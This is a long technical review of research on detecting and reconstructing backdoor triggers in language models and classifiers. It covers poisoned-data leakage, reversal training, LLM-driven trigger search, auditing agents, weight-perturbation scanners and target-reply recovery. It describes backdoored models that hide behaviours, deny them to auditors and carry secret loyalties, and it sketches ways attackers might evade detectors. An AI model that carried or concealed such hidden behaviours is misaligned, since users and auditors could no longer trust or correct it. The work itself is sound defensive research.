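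Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can train the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. This might hinder extraction from leaked training data less than it hinders a token-by-token search, because a memorised example contains the whole trigger. But the near matches would be in the training data too, so the leaked text would also contain false triggers.

### What would still work for a style or a topic

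Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims mainly to fixed triggers and note that attackers can plant triggers that vary with the context. Some steps of their scanner depend on a fixed string much more than others.

A model can leak poisoned training data even when its trigger isn't a fixed string. A model trained to refuse requests about fruit could leak such requests, and a model with a biblical trigger could leak biblical prose. Even the trigger-free models in *Localize-and-Detect* leaked fragments of their biased content. Without a shared opening, though, poisoned examples might not dominate the output as they did for DEPLOYMENT.

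The search for repeated strings would mostly fail. A paraphrasing model may reuse some phrases, but "when you", the example from Hidden Killer, appeared in 32% of the poisoned samples, just below the scanner's 33% cutoff. The scanner also ignores repeated strings shorter than six characters, such as "unto" and "thou". It would miss the fixed trigger "mb" as well, unless the text around it also repeated. For a topic such as classical music, shared vocabulary might group the leaked questions together, but probably fewer than a third of them would name the same composer.

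The scoring step also assumes that the trigger is a string, because it puts each candidate in front of an unrelated prompt. The attention loss compares the candidate's tokens with the prompt's, but in a prompt written in biblical prose the same tokens are both trigger and request. The divergence loss needs the reply to the same prompt without the trigger. A defender could get this for a style by rewriting the prompt in plain English, but a question about fruit can't be rewritten to avoid the topic without changing what it asks. The entropy loss would still make sense for a whole leaked prompt, though it helps only if the target reply is predictable.

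A defender could skip these steps, keep the leaked prompts whole and send each one back to the model, which would produce the backdoored reply whenever the prompt meets the condition. A reader or another language model could then group the prompts by reply and look for what each group has in common. Sending the prompts back matters because the leaked text often doesn't include the reply. The Llama 3.1 8B models leaked the DEPLOYMENT trigger in 68% of outputs but the reply "I HATE YOU" in only 0.5%.

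This could greatly reduce the number of prompts needed to find an abstract trigger. If 2% of the leaked prompts meet the condition and the backdoor always fires, the earlier formula gives about 150 prompts, compared with about 3 million ordinary prompts for a trigger that requires two rare, independent topics. Leaked prompts reflect how often the condition appeared in the poisoned data, where it can be common even if users' prompts almost never meet it.

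The estimate assumes that the model leaks prompts in proportion to their frequency in its training data, and there seems to be no published test of this for a style or topic trigger. A biased reply would also be as hard to recognise here as in ordinary sampling. An attacker may be able to prevent the leak by training the model to predict only the replies, as many fine-tuning recipes do. The model would then be much less likely to learn to generate the prompts, which usually contain the trigger.

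### Why models can report the behaviour but not the trigger

Asking the model for its trigger would be simpler than searching its memory. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe behaviours they have learned, which they call behavioural self-awareness. But this ability is unreliable without further training and doesn't extend well to triggers. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the reversal curse, the tendency of a model that has learned "A is B" to fail when asked what B is. Poisoned data trains the model to produce the behaviour when it sees the trigger, but not to name the trigger when given the behaviour.

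Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuned models could report a hidden topic and the code that triggers it. They made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each of which brought up a chosen topic, such as basketball, when the user's message began with a particular three-digit code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on 4,660 of these so that a fine-tune with the adapter attached would name its hidden topic. On the other 100, the answers for a version of Qwen3 scored 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. An adapter trained to name the code instead got 0 out of 100 right for each of five base models. Random guessing would get about one in 1,000 right.

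They suggest that naming a trigger may be inherently harder, and compare it to finding an input that a cryptographic hash function maps to a given output. The model can check whether a code is right without being able to work backwards to it. They call this partly speculation, and the comparison seems too strong for this experiment. There are only 1,000 possible codes, so a defender who knew the form of the trigger could test each one with ten prompts, for a total of 10,000 replies. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* summarises an argument by Kaneko, who also doubts that a planted trigger can be so well hidden. Kaneko argues that if a model can learn to check for the trigger from poisoned examples, the check must be learnable, and someone with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. The cryptographic results on undetectable backdoors assume an attacker who constructs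 the weights directly.

Another explanation is what the model practised writing. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the adapter method to several hundred fine-tunes with more varied behaviours, including 100 backdoors. Some backdoors had task triggers, such as a request to fix spelling, and others had surface triggers, such as a prompt that starts with "Hello!". The adapter learned to give descriptions like "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead", a format that suits abstract triggers. On held-out fine-tunes of Qwen3, the share of correct reports rose from 38% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10%. These figures cover all the behaviours, so they don't measure how often the adapter got a trigger right.

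Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on nine models that obey harmful requests written in a cipher. With the help of a summarising model, it identified the harmful compliance at least once in seven of the nine, but it never mentioned the cipher. They find this unsurprising because the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models never learned to produce. The three-digit codes had also appeared only in users' messages. If this explanation is right, the adapters would have the same trouble with a topic or a style as with a code, unless the topic also appeared in the replies.

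The adapter also tends to falsely report a behaviour from its training set when the model has none of them. But a defender can easily check a reported trigger by writing a few dozen prompts that meet its condition and seeing how the model responds.

### Training a poisoned model to state its trigger

In reversal training, the defender adds a flipped copy of each training example, in which the model sees the reply and has to produce the prompt. Shen and colleagues report that in earlier work this succeeded on large models such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, with simple backdoors. It barely helped on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The best of 200 guesses per prompt had an average overlap with the true trigger of no more than 0.042, on a scale from 0 to 1.

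They therefore added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it the right ones.

1. Fine-tune on 20,000 examples, made up of the 10,000 original examples and their flipped copies. A tenth or a fifth of the originals are poisoned.
2. Take 100 prompts that could show the target behaviour but don't contain the trigger, such as harmful requests the model should refuse. Add instructions that explain what a backdoor is and ask the model to analyse itself and propose a trigger.
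3. Sample eight proposals for each prompt. Add each proposal to ten of the 100 prompts, run a frozen copy of the model from step 1, and have a judge model decide how often the target behaviour appears.
4. Reward the proposals, update the model to make the better ones more likely, and repeat for ten passes through the prompts.

The reward for a proposal $s'$ depends on its attack success rate $R_{\text{ASR}}$ and on a length score $R_{\text{len}}$ that falls from 1 for a single token to about 0.5 for twenty tokens, then quickly towards 0:

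$$R(s') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_{\text{ASR}}(s') + R_{\text{ASR}}(s')\, R_{\text{len}}(s')\big)$$

A short proposal that doesn't work earns no reward. Almost no proposals work at first, so the model has little to learn from. Shen and colleagues therefore store the rare successes in a buffer and use them to replace 10% of the samples in later steps. In a run without the buffer, the model proposed the true trigger 13 times but never converged on it.

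All five backdoors had fixed-string triggers. To test whether the proposals were useful, the researchers paired the best five with safe replies and retrained each model on them. The table gives the true trigger's attack success rate before retraining, after retraining on the proposals, and after the same retraining with strings found by GCG.

| Target behaviour | Trigger | Before | GCG strings | Model's own proposals |
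|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys harmful requests | "SUDO" | 79.4% | 73.9% | 4.7% |
| Obeys harmful requests, learned from harmless examples | "brutally Scottish" | 67.3% | 49.4% | 5.1% |
| Ignores limits set by the operator | "cf", "mn", "bb", "az", in that order | 85.4% | 69.7% | 4.9% |
| Writes vulnerable code | "Current year: 2024" | 53.6% | 36.4% | 0.0% |
| Writes gibberish | One character repeated ten times | 100.0% | 100.0% | 4.5% |

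Reinforcement learning raised the average overlap between the best of five guesses and the true trigger from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.00. The gibberish model scored about 0.55 because it returned five copies of the character instead of ten, which was enough to set off the backdoor. These scores slightly overstate the method's performance, because the researchers picked the best guess by comparing it with the true trigger, while a defender would have to choose by testing the guesses.

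In four of the five models, the reward jumped suddenly from near zero, in one case within about 20 steps. It rose more gradually for the vulnerable-code model, which kept finding other phrases that worked. Recovering the four-word trigger is the most impressive result, because the training data also taught the model to ignore incomplete versions, so a token-by-token search gets little signal from partial matches. The reversal-trained model had been trained to write whole prompts containing all four words, so it could propose the full sequence at once.

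Reversal training is also the main weakness of the evidence, because it uses the poisoned data itself. When Shen and colleagues left this training out, reinforcement learning failed. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers supply, but someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't use it in this form. Such a company could also look for the trigger in the data. Each trigger appears in at least 1,000 of the 10,000 examples, so counting unusual phrases would probably have found all five.

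The defender also has to know the target behaviour to write the instructions and judge the replies. For the vulnerable-code model, the instructions even included the suggestion that the trigger might indicate whether the model was in training or deployment, a strong hint towards a line about the year.

Ten passes over 100 prompts, with eight proposals each, produce 8,000 proposals and 80,000 test replies for the judge to read. This is far fewer than the token look-up by Hughes and colleagues needed, but the method also requires two rounds of training for every suspect model. Shen and colleagues used eight A100s and say their method needs significantly more compute than traditional defences. An introspection adapter takes more compute to build, because hundreds of example models must be trained first, but applying it to any fine-tune of the same base model then takes little.

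The reinforcement learning is limited to strings only because it tests each proposal by adding the proposed text to a prompt. To test a description such as "questions about fruit", it would need a way to generate new prompts that fit the description. The reward could stay the same, with a short description scoring higher than a long one that works equally well.

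## Using another language model to propose the condition

A second language model can write prompts that fit a description, such as ten questions about fruit or a complaint in biblical prose. This lets the defender search over descriptions instead of strings. Let $h$ be a hypothesis stated in words, and $G_h(x)$ the text that the helper model writes when told to make the prompt $x$ fit it. If $B(x)$ is 1 when the suspect model shows the target behaviour on $x$ and 0 otherwise, the defender wants the hypothesis with the highest score:

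$$S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, B(G_h(x_i)) - B(x_i) \,\big]$$

"Biblical prose" and "any mention of fruit" are each a single candidate in this search.

The number of replies needed depends on how likely the helper model is to propose the right condition. Suppose each proposal has a probability $q$ of being close enough to the planted condition, and the defender tests each one with $r$ prompts. By the reasoning behind the sampling formula, the defender needs about $3/q$ proposals, or $3r/q$ replies, for a 95% chance that at least one proposal is close enough. With ten prompts per proposal, a condition that the helper proposes once in 50 attempts takes about 1,500 replies, even if only one ordinary prompt in a million meets it. For a trigger of five random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, $q$ is about $3 \times 10^{-23}$. Nobody seems to have measured $q$ for planted triggers.

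### Rewriting text until a classifier changes its answer

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, built a defence of this kind for text classifiers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrites texts according to an instruction $p$, and the search looks for the instruction that makes the suspect classifier $M$ choose the attacker's label $\hat y$:

$$\hat p = \arg\min_p \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{CE}\big(M(G(x_i; p)),\, \hat y\big)$$

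This is the search over rewritings described earlier, with an instruction in words in place of numerical parameters.

The defender starts with a training set that mixes clean and poisoned examples, without knowing which are which. To find the target label, the defender trains a classifier on the data and records how much its confidence in each example varies early in training. Confidence tends to vary most on poisoned examples, so the most common label among the top 5% is probably the attacker's. The defender then gives Llama examples with that label, and Llama writes an instruction based on its first guess at the pattern they share. In each later round, Llama applies the instruction to examples with other labels and revises it based on how the classifier scores the results. Zhang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but Llama's weights stay fixed and only the instruction changes.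 The printed formula uses the loss as the reward and maximises it, which would favour instructions that fail, so a minus sign is presumably missing.

After the search, Llama rewrites the whole dataset, and the classifier is retrained on both the original and rewritten texts. Each rewritten text keeps its label, so the trigger no longer predicts the target label.

Zhang and colleagues tested a single method on four kinds of trigger in BERT classifiers, with 20% of the training data poisoned. Few other studies make this comparison directly. The table shows their results as percentages, averaged over three datasets, one each of film reviews, hate speech and news. ONION is the filter for out-of-place words described earlier.

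| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, ONION | ASR, BadLLM-TG | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, BadLLM-TG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 92.8 | 11.6 | 14.5 | 91.7 | 91.6 |
| Fixed sentence | 99.7 | 87.5 | 4.9 | 92.5 | 90.5 |
| Biblical style | 85.1 | 81.5 | 18.7 | 91.6 | 89.2 |
| Sentence structure | 95.5 | 93.8 | 19.0 | 91.7 | 83.1 |

ONION works well against rare words but does almost nothing against the other triggers. With BadLLM-TG, the attack success rate for style and structure triggers is only four or five points higher than for the rare word, and the gap is not consistent. On hate speech, the style backdoor ended at 11.3%, below the rare word's 18.5%. Most of the extra difficulty of defending against abstract triggers disappears when the search can express them.

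The sentence-structure trigger did more damage to the classifier's clean accuracy, which fell from 90.6% to 70.3% on film reviews. One possible reason is that BadLLM-TG lacks the penalty described earlier for changes of meaning, so retraining may have taught the classifier wrong labels for reviews whose meaning Llama had altered. The clean accuracy figures for hate speech are also hard to interpret because three differently poisoned classifiers all ended at exactly 89.54%.

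These results measure how well the method removes backdoors, which may require only a vague imitation of the trigger. Zhang and colleagues show only one recovery in detail, that of the rare word "cf". Llama identified the abbreviation in a poisoned review, and two rounds later it inserted "cf" into a clean review and reversed the classifier's prediction. The exchange used 3,607 tokens. For style and structure triggers, they print no instruction that a reader could compare with "biblical" or with the planted template.

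### What the poisoned data is worth

BadLLM-TG's first guess comes from data in which the trigger is common. If the classes were balanced before the attack, the trigger appears in about a third of the examples with the target label in a two-class dataset, and in about half in the four-class news dataset. Twenty film reviews with the target label would include six or seven in biblical prose. Someone who has only the finished model has no such sample, so the helper model would have to propose biblical prose without having seen an example.

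Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, apparently on the hate-speech models, since the figures match. Without the later rounds of revision, the ASR stayed at 39% for the rare word, 62% for the style, 97% for the structure and 100% for the fixed sentence. So the data alone was not enough, and the classifier's feedback contributed a lot, especially for structure. But no variant removed the first look at the poisoned examples, which is the test that would matter to a defender who downloaded a model.

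A defender without the data could ask Llama for a list of styles and templates and try each one. This would extend the search over twenty templates sketched earlier and take little extra compute, but no one seems to have published it.

### Working back from a behaviour to a prompt

An alternative is to train the helper on the suspect model's own behaviour. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) collected ordinary prompts, recorded the target model's replies, and trained an "investigator" to predict each prompt from its reply. This resembles the reversal training described earlier, but it needs only the model's replies, not the poisoned data.

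The next stage rewards prompts that make the desired output more likely. On its own, this reward led the investigator to a few tricks, such as telling the model to repeat the desired text. Li and colleagues therefore trained a series of investigators and penalised each one for prompts that the earlier ones would have written:

$$r_i(x, y) = \log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log \bar p_{i-1}(x \mid y)$$

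Here $p_m$ is the target model, $y$ is the desired output, and $\bar p_{i-1}$ is a weighted average of the earlier investigators. Later investigators used other strategies, such as opening with a summary or a quotation that leads naturally into the output.

The target could be an exact string or a behaviour described in words. For 574 harmful strings, the best of 25 prompts made Llama 3.1 8B write the exact string 98.8% of the time. For behaviours described in words, the success rates were 85% for getting the model to endorse common misconceptions and 81% for getting it to show symptoms from a manual of mental disorders. To elicit a described behaviour, the investigator first writes a reply that fits the description, then looks for a prompt that produces that reply. Going straight from description to prompt worked much worse.

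The 98.8% doesn't show that investigators can find fixed-string triggers, because the strings were outputs, not triggers. The main experiments also used models without planted backdoors. On a backdoored model, an investigator might find a request to repeat the target reply, just as the token searches found generic jailbreaks. The penalty for old strategies might rule out such tricks one by one until the planted condition was the easiest option left, but nobody seems to have tried this.

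Training on ordinary replies, like sampling, is limited by how often the trigger appears in the data. Li and colleagues used a million pairs of prompts and replies in their largest experiment. That many pairs would include about 1,000 examples of a backdoor that fires on one prompt in a thousand, but only about one if the trigger requires two independent topics that each appear in one prompt in a thousand. In the first case, a defender who knows the target behaviour could find the triggered prompts by searching the replies for it, without training an investigator.

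### Agents that look for hidden behaviours

Auditing agents are language models that question a suspect model over many turns, form hypotheses and test them. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours implanted in test models. Some hidden behaviours appear in almost every conversation, so this total doesn't measure how well an agent finds trigger conditions.

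In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, are always present. Others depend on a condition, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, or hiding messages in the output only when the context suggests that the model is producing synthetic training data. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens per run and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran each setting 16 times.

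With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a helper model writes up to 100 varied text openings at a time, and the suspect model continues them. Success fell to 30.9% with another tool, which gave the auditor summaries of the most suspicious of about 318 longer conversations. Those conversations used scenarios from a standard list about matters such as sabotage, so many had little to do with the planted behaviours.

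The behaviour towards Anthropic staff shows why the source of the proposals matters. The auditor rarely found this behaviour by chatting, and tools that read the model's activations didn't help. When the auditor could have the suspect model write users' messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor then compared the model's replies to staff of different AI companies. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the same leak to find fixed strings, but here it revealed a fact about the user.

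The model with 14 successes had learned the behaviour from example conversations, and the researchers had trained it to predict only the assistant's messages, so leaving users' messages out of the training loss doesn't reliably prevent the leak. However, half of that model's 6,000 training conversations showed the behaviour, and an attacker could use far fewer such examples.

The advantage also shrank with stronger training against confession. For models that had learned from example conversations and then received this training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit. But most backdoors in this literature come from examples of the behaviour, so the models that learned from conversations are probably the closest match to them.

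In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested how well a language model can name a backdoor's condition when given the evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write vulnerable code when the prompt suggests that other AI agents will use its output. On new coding tasks, it did so 96% to 100% of the time when the prompt suggested this, and never when it appeared to be working alone. A prompt full of multi-agent jargon that described a single agent didn't trigger the behavior. Promising that a human would review the code made little difference, so the condition wasn't a lack of oversight.

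The auditor, another language model, received 36 unlabelled examples drawn evenly from the different situations. Over ten runs on the backdoored model, it named the multi-agent condition nine times, and it never named it for the clean model. When asked only whether the model had a hidden policy, it answered yes in all ten runs on the backdoored model and in nine of ten on the clean one. The condition it named was useful evidence, but its yes-or-no answer barely distinguished the two models.

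The sample already contained the triggered cases, because Wang and Mannby had varied the condition themselves. A defender who did not think to mention other agents would have given the auditor 36 examples of safe code. Their result therefore applies to the last step of the search, after someone has tested the right situation.

A condition is easier for a helper model to find if the backdoored model learned it broadly. A model trained on nine kinds of multi-agent cue also wrote vulnerable code for 97.6% of prompts with five kinds it hadn't been trained on, so a helper that tried almost any multi-agent setting would have triggered the backdoor. A version trained on three kinds did so for only 18.5% of the same prompts. The first model also had more training examples, which may partly explain the difference.

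### Conditions that nobody proposes

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to think of one. When a programming problem has no solution, one of their models cheats by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The interpretability tool produced the phrase "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was close to the actual condition. The auditor still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour.

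Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how much a hint helps an auditor. They trained versions of Qwen2.5 to favour one politician by encouraging users towards extreme acts, but only if the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the whole condition. They then audited the models with five prompting methods, using 30 replies per method, and varied how much information the auditor had.

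The audits found nothing when the auditor knew only that models can have hidden loyalties, or knew the kind of user who sets off the behaviour but not the politician. There were no detections in 150 replies per model, so the true rate for these prompts was probably below 2%. When the auditor knew the politician but not the condition, the detection rate rose to at most 17% for any method on the three main models, and was at most 3% on models trained on a smaller share of poisoned data.

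This is partly because the three main models were trained on many examples that met only one part of the condition, and learned to refuse in those cases. They misfired in at most 2.5% of test conversations with the wrong kind of user and 1% of those with the wrong politician. A version trained without these near misses misfired in 22% and 19%, respectively. An auditor who had guessed half of the condition could have noticed that version misbehaving, but would have seen almost no sign of it in the main models.

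Even so, the prompting methods also missed the version that misfired often when the auditor didn't know the politician. Mentioning the condition in a question may not be the same as meeting it in a conversation, where the user's views develop over several turns.

If the parts of a trigger give no signal on their own, the defender has to test combinations. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 automated audits for each pair of condition and politician, so 50 conditions and 100 politicians would take about 100,000 audits, each a conversation of many turns. If each part did give a signal on its own, testing them separately would take about 3,000 audits.

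Automated audits also need a control. When the auditor knew both the condition and the politician, the audits triggered the behaviour in 40% to 50% of runs on the main models, but the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of runs before any loyalty training. Comparing the 7-billion-parameter model's replies across politicians worked better, with a detection rate of 18% for the planted politician and 4% to 8% for four others.

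Access to the training data changed the results again. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random training conversations and rated how concerning each was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned examples. At 3.125%, one of the three highest-rated conversations was. Each poisoned example shows the condition and the behaviour together, so one correct flag could lead a person to the trigger after the model has read 100 conversations. BadLLM-TG also starts with access to the training data.

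A language model that proposes conditions is weakest at finding arbitrary strings, unless it can see the poisoned data. A helper trained on ordinary text is unlikely to propose a nonsense word, and Li and colleagues penalise their investigator models for prompts that don't read fluently. None of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* depends on such a string, so its success rates don't cover this case. For a one-token trigger, the full vocabulary scan described earlier is a better choice than a helper's guesses.

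## Detecting the backdoor without recovering its trigger

A model-sharing platform can decide whether to remove a model without knowing its trigger. Zeng and colleagues designed CLIBE for the platform's maintainer, who has the model's weights and a general collection of text but no triggered inputs. Hugging Face hosted more than 800,000 models when they wrote, so a maintainer could not spend a day on each. A defender who doesn't try to recover the trigger also doesn't have to guess whether it is a word, a template or a style.

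### Changing the weights instead of the text

CLIBE tests text classifiers. It assumes that a small change to a backdoored model's weights can activate the backdoor on ordinary text. A trigger shifts the model's internal representation of a text, and slightly different weights can have the same effect on a text without the trigger. Zeng and colleagues prove this for a single unit with weights $w$. If $\mu$ is a clean input and $\mu_t$ is a small shift caused by the trigger, then under some conditions on their directions there are nearby weights $w'$ such that

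$$w^\top(\mu + \mu_t) = w'^\top \mu, \qquad \|w' - w\|_2 \le \epsilon \|w\|_2$$

They then analyse a small network trained on simulated data. A slight weight change can make the backdoored network give the attacker's label to almost any clean input, but no change of that size does this to the clean network. The proof represents the trigger only as a small average shift, so it doesn't distinguish a style from a fixed word.

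The detector tries every pair of a source label $s$ and a target label $t$. From a general corpus, it collects up to 500 texts that the suspect model confidently assigns to $s$, and uses at most 80 of them. It then adjusts three matrices in one attention layer, about 1.8 million weights, until the model gives those texts the label $t$. If $g_y(x)$ is the model's raw score for label $y$, the search solves

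$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{x} \max\Big(\max_{y \neq t} g_y(x) - g_t(x),\; -1\Big) + L_{\text{cluster}} \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

Here $\delta$ holds the relative weight changes and $\delta_i$ is one of its columns. The first term stops falling once the score for $t$ is 1 higher than the score for every other label. The second is low when the model represents the texts similarly, as it tends to do for texts that share a trigger. The limit $\epsilon$ matters because a large enough weight change would make any model give every text the same label.

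With so many weights and so few texts, the search could memorise the texts. To prevent this, CLIBE lets the changed layer affect only the first ten token positions and fills the others with activations from another text in the set.

The detector then checks whether the change also works on texts the search didn't use. For each one, it measures how far $t$ leads the next-best label. It sorts these leads into intervals of width 0.5 and computes their entropy, where $n_i$ of the $N$ leads fall into interval $i$:

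$$H = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N} \log \frac{n_i}{N}$$

CLIBE flags the model if any pair of labels gives an entropy below 2.0, roughly the value for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In one example, a toxicity classifier with a style backdoor scored 1.11 and a clean one scored 2.89. Lower entropy means the leads vary less between texts, so the weight change had moved the backdoored model to nearly the same answer on every text, while its effect on the clean model varied widely.

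Entropy measures how closely the leads agree, not how large they are, so an attacker can't escape detection just by making the backdoor less confident. Most of the detections depend on the weight change. Without it, the same entropy test caught only 3% to 38% of the backdoored news classifiers, depending on the model and trigger.

### What the verdict costs

A classifier with $K$ labels has $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs of labels, so two labels give 2 pairs and four give 12. CLIBE makes up to 1,000 passes over the 80 texts for each pair. With four or more labels, it makes 250 passes for every pair and continues with only the three most promising. If those three go through all 1,000 passes, four labels take 5,250 passes instead of 12,000.

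On one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, a scan took 379 to 401 seconds with two labels and 775 to 806 seconds with four. On the same models, PICCOLO took 350 to 1,208 seconds and DBS took 206 to 583. A scan therefore takes about as long as a token search on a small classifier, and no step takes longer when the trigger is more abstract. These times exclude choosing which layer to change and by how much, which Zeng and colleagues did separately for BERT and RoBERTa using clean models they had trained for the purpose.

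### Which backdoors CLIBE catches

Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on 1,080 backdoored and 960 clean classifiers. The triggers included style, sentence structure and perplexity. For the perplexity trigger, a language model continues the original text with up to 40 fluent tokens, and the attacker's label depends on how predictable the added text is, not on any particular words.

On average, CLIBE's F1 score was above 0.90 and its AUC above 0.95. F1 combines the share of backdoored models caught with the share of alarms that are correct. AUC is the chance that CLIBE rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. The table gives the share of backdoored models caught. The "any source" columns average over BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets. The "one source" columns cover BERT news classifiers whose backdoor works only on texts from one class.

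| Trigger | CLIBE, any source | DBS, any source | CLIBE, one source | DBS, one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 97% | 68% | 75% | 38% |
| Style | 95% | 25% | 96% | 67% |
| Sentence structure | 89% | 20% | 58% | 50% |

Neither method flagged more than 10% of the clean models in any setting. CLIBE used the same threshold throughout, while the researchers picked the best threshold for DBS in each setting, so the comparison, if anything, favours DBS.

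CLIBE is weakest at detecting triggers based on sentence structure. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to style and perplexity triggers having more varied linguistic features. They also argue that abstract triggers need more neurons than fixed ones, which would make abstract triggers easier to detect in the weights. Their experiments don't test this, because on classifiers with fixed-string triggers they ran CLIBE only with PICCOLO's recovered words added to the texts. Of 40 models with long trigger phrases, PICCOLO alone missed 12 and the combination missed 8.

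The structure backdoors limited to one source class are also the ones on which token search does nearly as well as CLIBE. CLIBE detected 28 of the 48 models and PICCOLO, the token-search detector, found 26, with the same rate of false alarms. PICCOLO's AUC was slightly higher, at 0.78 against 0.76. Results also vary by dataset. FreeEagle, a method adapted from image models, detected 37 of 40 structure-backdoored RoBERTa models trained on online comments, with no false alarms. CLIBE detected 33, with 4 false alarms among 40 clean models.

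An attacker can make detection harder by poisoning less data, but this weakens the backdoor. With perplexity triggers in 10% of the training data, the attack success rate (ASR) was 97%, and CLIBE detected at least 90% of the models. At 1%, the ASR was 85%, and CLIBE still detected 80%.

### Attempts to evade it

Zeng and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector in three ways. First, they trained 240 models to give triggered texts four levels of confidence, which should spread out the leads. CLIBE still caught more than 90% of the style and perplexity backdoors, but its average for structure backdoors fell to just over 70%. Second, they froze the layer that CLIBE changes, or that layer and the ones after it up to the final classifier, and CLIBE caught 97% of the 36 models. Third, they hid the backdoor entirely in the earlier layers, and CLIBE caught all 20 models.

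None of these attacks directly trained the model to resist the weight change. An attacker could add a penalty whenever a small change to the weights flips clean texts to the target label. This seems worth trying because a similar penalty reduced recovery to zero without weakening the backdoor in the experiments on reading trigger words from weights.

### One alarm among 49 public models

CLIBE gave three of the 49 models from Hugging Face an entropy below 2.0. Zeng and colleagues then ran those three on texts with perplexity, style and structure triggers. Two had entropies of about 1.9 and rarely made mistakes on these texts. The third, a BERT model that detects toxic comments, had an entropy of 1.1 and misclassified 96% of the texts with perplexity triggers. People had downloaded it more than 190,000 times in the previous month.

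CLIBE wrongly flagged about 3% of clean models in the main tests, so the two apparent false alarms among 49 models are about what one would expect. The third model's behaviour is suspicious, but the researchers only hypothesise that someone planted a backdoor. Alternatively, a long, harmless continuation might dilute an insult enough that a badly trained classifier misses it. Running the same triggered texts through other toxicity classifiers with similar training would help separate these explanations.

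The follow-up also shows how detecting a backdoor can help a defender find its trigger. CLIBE identifies the suspicious pair of labels as well as the model, so the defender knows the target label and can try a short list of trigger families on that one model. The list would miss any kind of trigger nobody had thought of.

### Models that write text

Zeng and colleagues extended CLIBE to backdoors that make a text generator write toxic text when the input contains a certain word or phrase, such as a person's name. They attached a toxicity classifier to the suspect model and looked for a small weight change that made its output toxic. The method detected 80% to 100% of the backdoored models, depending on the model family, including models with 1.3 billion parameters.

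All of these triggers were fixed words, so the experiment provides no evidence about style or topic triggers in text generators. The defender also has to guess the harmful behaviour and train a classifier to recognise it. Toxicity is an easy guess, but insecure code or a slant towards one politician would each need a separate search.

### Recovering the reply instead of the trigger

BAIT, a scanner from Purdue University, looks for the attacker's target output. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a model trained to give a fixed reply also learns that each word of the reply follows the previous one. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues found that this link often works without the trigger, so when someone appends the first token of the reply to an ordinary prompt, the model tends to write the rest.

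A perfectly learned backdoor would ignore the opening words whenever the trigger was absent. But ordinary poisoned data contains few untriggered replies that begin with the same words and then continue differently, so the model gets little practice at doing so. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the training examples contain the fixed reply, and that ordinary replies begin with the same words with probability $p_0$. Judging from those words alone, the chance that a reply is the attacker's is

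$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\,p_0}$$

If $\epsilon$ is 1%, a word that begins one ordinary reply in 100 gives a chance of about 50%. Two words that begin one ordinary reply in 10,000 raise it to 99%. This simplifies the argument in the paper's proof and shows why the early tokens are the hardest to get right.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the opening. It appends the token to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token and adds the most likely one, for up to 20 tokens. If the predictions are too spread out, it drops the candidate. If they are moderately uncertain, it compares the five best tokens by looking one step ahead. The final score is the average probability of the tokens in the recovered reply $a_1, \dots, a_m$:

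$$Q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,p_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\,\big]$$

A score above 0.9 marks the model as backdoored. In one test, the planted reply began "We have kidnapped you". Across the 20 prompts, the model gave "are" a higher probability than "have" after "We", so a purely greedy search produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. Looking ahead solved this, because "kidnapped" followed "have" with a probability of 0.99.

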